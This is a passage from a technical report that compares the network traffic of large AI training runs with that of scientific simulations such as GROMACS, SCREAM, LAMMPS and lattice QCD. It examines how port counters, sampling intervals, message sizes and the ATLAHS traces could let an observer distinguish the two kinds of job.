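The amount of data each rank sends in a ring all-reduce hardly changes as the ring grows. *CALIPER* (Lahmer, Seibel and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's benchmark for collectives accounts for this by multiplying the speed a program experiences by 2(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of ranks, to get the load on the links. Adding ranks increases the number of rounds and makes the pieces smaller. In a ring of 10,000 ranks, a 20 MB bucket of gradients would travel in pieces of 2 kB, much smaller than a GROMACS halo message.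 Large training runs usually avoid such long rings by dividing each copy of the model over many GPUs, so that only the matching GPUs in different copies exchange gradients.

### The same jobs on 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 405 billion parameters on 9,984 GPUs, with 78 copies of the model on 128 GPUs each. Each GPU holds 3.2 billion parameters and 6.3 GB of gradients, and sends 12.5 GB per iteration around a ring of 78 GPUs. With a batch of 16 million tokens, an iteration lasts 9.7 seconds, so each GPU sends an average of 1.3 GB/s. Pipeline messages add about 0.2 GB/s if the hidden size is 16,384 and eight GPUs share each message. Tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the node.

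This 1.5 GB/s is a sixth of the rate for Llama 8B, where every GPU held a whole model and exchanged all its gradients every 0.84 seconds. Training a larger model on more accelerators can therefore put less traffic on each port.

The table shows the other jobs at the same size. All entries are estimates, and the simulations have the same amount of work per accelerator as before.

| Job | Problem on 10,000 accelerators | Main cycle | Average bandwidth to other nodes, per accelerator |
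|---|---|---|---|
| Dense training | 405 billion parameters, 16 million tokens per batch | 9.7 s | 1.5 GB/s |
| Mixture-of-experts training | DeepSeek-V3 with a batch ten times as large | 23 s | 17–33 GB/s |
| GROMACS with PME | 150 million atoms | 1 ms (assumed) | 2 GB/s |
| LAMMPS with the smallest DPA4C network | 20 billion atoms | 0.27 s | 0.03 GB/s |
| SCREAM | Whole globe at 5.9 km | 18 ms | 0.2 GB/s |
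| Lattice QCD | 320⁴ sites | 1.2 ms | 17–22 GB/s during a solve |

GROMACS would load the network about as much as the dense training job, and the lattice QCD simulation would load it about as much as the mixture-of-experts job. A regulator who set a minimum bandwidth low enough to include dense training would also flag GROMACS and lattice QCD. LAMMPS and SCREAM would fall below that minimum, and training that synchronises only once every 100 iterations could too.

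GROMACS traffic would also be uneven across GPUs. The one PME GPU in each node would send about 7 GB/s, while the other three would each send less than 0.3 GB/s. In the dense training job, every GPU has the same share of the gradients if the developer divides the layers evenly.

SCREAM would need a coarser grid than in the record run to keep 192 elements on each GPU. Each dynamics step would then cover about 15 simulated seconds instead of 8.33, but still take 18 milliseconds of real time. ICON's published runs with 1.25-kilometre cells used both fewer and more than 10,000 GPUs. Interpolating between them gives about ten atmosphere steps and 1.7 ocean steps per second, with an ocean coupling every 5.9 seconds.

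### Which simulations reach this size as one job

The climate models SCREAM and ICON have each run a single simulation on more than 20,000 accelerators. Simulating a decade at SCREAM's record speed would take about 260,000 accelerator-days, close to the 290,000 estimated earlier for a training run at the European threshold. The Frontier accelerators that SCREAM used are slower than the H100s in that estimate, but a provider who selected jobs by accelerator-days alone would still have to examine the simulation.

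Materials simulations do too, as the LAMMPS tests on 8,192 nodes and the trillion-atom run on Aurora show, although some of these runs lasted only a few steps. It is less certain whether lattice QCD does. Physicists want to spread one lattice over about 10,000 nodes, but the job on 43,008 GPUs of El Capitan consisted of 1,344 independent problems.

GROMACS is the least likely to run at this scale. At 20,000 atoms per GPU, a run on 10,000 GPUs would need 200 million atoms, or 150 million if a quarter of the GPUs were reserved for PME. At the usual density, 200 million atoms fill a cube 126 nanometres wide. Doijade and colleagues point out that some fields can use a larger machine by refining their grid, but molecular dynamics cannot. The atom is already its smallest unit, so a larger machine requires a simulation with more atoms.

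A biologist with 10,000 GPUs would more likely run an ensemble than one large simulation. If each simulation had 720,000 atoms and used 32 GPUs, as in one of the tests on Eos, 312 would fit. Port counters could show the same load as for one large simulation, but flow records would show 312 groups of 32 GPUs with almost no traffic between them. A batch of small training runs could produce the same grouping, but each run would have only 1/312 of the machine's computing power.

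### What the sampling interval hides

A port counter can show only the average traffic between two readings. In the Llama 8B job with its gradient exchange spread over the backward pass, each node sends 54 GB/s for 0.56 seconds and almost nothing for the next 0.28. Readings every tenth of a second range from zero to 54 GB/s and show the cycle.

A one-second reading always contains a whole cycle, which contributes 30 GB, plus 0.16 seconds of the next, which adds between zero and 9 GB. The readings therefore vary only between 30 and 39 GB/s. Over a minute, the average stays within 1% of 36 GB/s. If an iteration took exactly one second, every one-second reading would be the same and the cycle would not show in them.

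*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* gives a formula for this effect in power meters, which also fits byte counters. For a cycle that repeats *f* times per second and readings averaged over *τ* seconds, the share of the swing that remains is

|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

For training traffic that cycles 0.9 times per second, a one-second average leaves 11% of the swing. A signal's power is proportional to the square of its swing, so only about 1% of the power remains. The next table applies the formula to byte counters read at three intervals and includes the estimated ICON cycles on 10,000 GPUs.

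| Cycle | Length | Read every 0.1 s | Read every 1 s | Read every 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROMACS step | 0.24 ms | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| SCREAM dynamics step | 18 ms | 6% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
| LAMMPS step | 0.27 s | 79% | 7% | Under 1% |
| ICON ocean step | 0.59 s | 95% | 15% | Under 1% |
| Llama 8B iteration | 0.84 s | 98% | 15% | Under 1% |
| Lattice QCD force update | 3.9 s | 100% | 90% | 2% |
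| ICON ocean coupling | 5.9 s | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 iteration | 23 s | 100% | 100% | 11% |

These figures are shares of the swing in traffic, however large or small that swing is. ICON's coupling sends so little data that its cycle could be hard to see even at full strength.

Infrequent readings can also make a fast cycle look like a slow one, as with power meters. With one reading per second, the Llama 8B iteration would appear as a weak cycle of 5.3 seconds, and ICON's ocean step as one of 3.3 seconds. The lattice simulation's real cycle, at 3.9 seconds, lies between them. An observer can tell real cycles from false ones by changing the interval between readings. With readings every 0.7 seconds, the false Llama cycle would shift to 4.2 seconds, while the lattice cycle would stay at 3.9.

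Traffic from other jobs can also alter a cadence, though moderate delays have little effect. Bonato and colleagues modelled Grok on 4,096 GPUs with some messages taking 250 microseconds instead of 5. An iteration took 5% longer when a tenth of the messages were delayed, and more than 24% longer when half were.

### Telling the closest pairs apart

In the examples here, the transposes of an FFT send smaller messages than the all-to-alls of a mixture-of-experts model. The messages in GROMACS are 37 kB, about a 200th of the 7 MB that two ranks exchange in DeepSeek-V3. However, message size would not distinguish every simulation that uses FFTs from a mixture-of-experts model. A turbulence simulation with a billion grid points on each of 10,000 GPUs would send 40 MB to each partner, assuming a pencil decomposition and 4 bytes per point.

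A better test is whether the amounts of data sent change from one exchange to the next, as they do in a mixture-of-experts model but not in an FFT. Flow records could show this if each record covered a single message. The difference shrinks as training evens out the use of the experts, and it disappears if the developer pads every message to the same length.

Halo traffic looks most like pipeline traffic when a LAMMPS force field passes intermediate values between ranks. The order in which ports become active distinguishes them, because all ranks in a simulation exchange halos at about the same time, whereas pipeline stages start one after another.

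With 16 stages in the 405-billion-parameter example, each copy of the model would process about 25 micro-batches of 8,192 tokens. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, the first micro-batch reaches the last stage about 1.2 seconds after the iteration begins. An observer taking readings every tenth of a second could detect this delay once per iteration. Giving each stage 12 separate blocks of layers, as in the Nemotron run, would shorten the delay to about 0.1 seconds. The observer would then need faster readings or have to look for the gradient exchange between copies.

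A lattice solver and a training job that spreads out its gradient exchange can both keep a port busy for seconds at a time. When they do, the clearest difference between them is in their smallest messages. The solver in the example performs about 1,700 global reductions per second, each of one or two numbers. At least 12 of the Llama 8B job's 202 collectives per iteration were ring collectives, so it could have performed at most about 230 such reductions per second, and probably performed far fewer.

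An observer needs a packet capture to detect these reductions, and the test would be weaker for solvers that need few of them. In that case, the observer could count each rank's communication partners, since a lattice divided in all four dimensions gives each rank eight neighbours, with equal traffic in both directions.

### Simulations and AI now share communication libraries

The software that sends the messages also used to help distinguish simulations from AI programs. Fan and colleagues describe MPI as the standard in scientific computing, while AI programs rely on NCCL or, on AMD GPUs, its counterpart RCCL. As simulations move to GPUs, MPI versions that read GPU memory directly have become common, but some simulations now use libraries that AI programs also use.

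NVSHMEM is an NVIDIA library that lets a program running on one GPU write directly into the memory of another. Doijade and colleagues used it for the redesigned GROMACS halo exchange. They list other software that uses it, including QUDA, the equation-solving library PETSc, a conjugate gradient solver, software for graph neural networks and a neural-network toolkit from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The FFT library that GROMACS uses across nodes is also built on it. An observer who could recognise NVSHMEM from its packets would therefore learn little about the purpose of the job.

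AI training can also include traffic patterns found in simulations. The Livermore toolkit uses NVSHMEM to divide convolutions by region, so that several GPUs process parts of the same image. A convolution combines each pixel with those around it, so GPUs with adjacent regions must swap their boundary pixels. Training this way therefore involves a halo exchange as well as a gradient all-reduce.

Compression could make the patterns harder to read. Fan and colleagues list new libraries that compress messages before sending them, some for scientific programs and others for AI. How much a message shrinks can depend on its contents, so two halo messages with the same number of atoms might differ in length. An FFT's messages could then vary in size as expected for a mixture-of-experts model, and LLMPrism's rule of counting message sizes would fail more often.

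### The ATLAHS traces

The collection that Shen and colleagues released with *ATLAHS* in 2025 is a good starting point for testing these differences directly because it stores AI and scientific programs in one format. However, the two groups come from very different machines.

| | AI traces | Scientific traces |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Llama 7B and 70B, three mixture-of-experts models, a recommendation model | LAMMPS, ICON, LULESH, HPCG, CloverLeaf, OpenMX |
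| Configurations | 8 | 15 |
| Size | 4 to 256 GPUs on 4 to 64 nodes | 8 to 64 nodes with one MPI rank each |
| Processors | GH200 chips on Alps | 20-core Intel Xeon CPUs on a test cluster |
| Network | 200 gigabits per second, Dragonfly layout | 56 gigabits per second, fat-tree layout |

A classifier trained on these traces could score well just by recognising the older cluster. With the network parameters that Shen and colleagues used, a 100,000-byte message takes about 8 microseconds on Alps and 33 on the CPU cluster. ATLAHS can partly correct for this by replaying both groups of traces on the same simulated network and multiplying the calculation times by a factor to imitate faster processors. Its predicted running times for scientific programs were within 5% of the measured ones.

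This factor does not account for differences between the CPU and GPU versions of a program, which may send different messages. When LAMMPS runs on GPUs, for example, it often doesn't send the messages that return forces.

The AI traces also cover only two iterations each, after five warm-up iterations. That is too short to measure how much the cadence varies or to compare it with a simulation's slower cycles. For scientific programs, ATLAHS replaces each MPI collective with a series of messages, using an algorithm the user selects, and that algorithm determines which ranks appear as partners. ATLAHS also replaces AI traffic inside a node with waiting time, which is appropriate when the observer sees only the scale-out network.

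Other traces in the same format could fill some of the gaps. Bonato and colleagues added traces of their Grok jobs and of language model inference. The LLAMP tools can record MILC, which would add lattice QCD. Programs that rearrange their messages while they run are harder to capture in a trace. NAMD, a molecular dynamics program, adapts its communication to the network delay, so a trace from one network may not show how it behaves on another.

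### What a direct test would need

A convincing test would run current GPU versions of the simulations and several kinds of training on the same cluster, with the same number of accelerators. The traffic recordings would have to last at least several minutes to include DeepSeek-V3's 23-second iterations and a lattice trajectory of 6.5 minutes. The researchers would then reduce the recordings to what an observer could collect, such as port counters read once a second or flow records without message boundaries.

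They should also include shared networks. Shen and colleagues replayed Llama and LULESH together on a simulated cluster whose upper links had a quarter of the capacity of the lower ones. Llama took 36% longer when they scattered the two jobs over random nodes than when they kept each job together. A classifier trained on the traffic timing of an undisturbed job might not recognise that job under these conditions.

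Lahmer and colleagues note that network simulators can match the measurements used to adjust them and still fail on a different workload or a larger system. A classifier may fail in the same way, because a monitor will encounter simulations that nobody has recorded before. Researchers should therefore keep some programs, machines and job sizes entirely out of the training data.

ATLAHS has too few scientific configurations to establish that a classifier's false-positive rate is low. Even if a classifier flagged none of the 15, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent simulations with no false positives.
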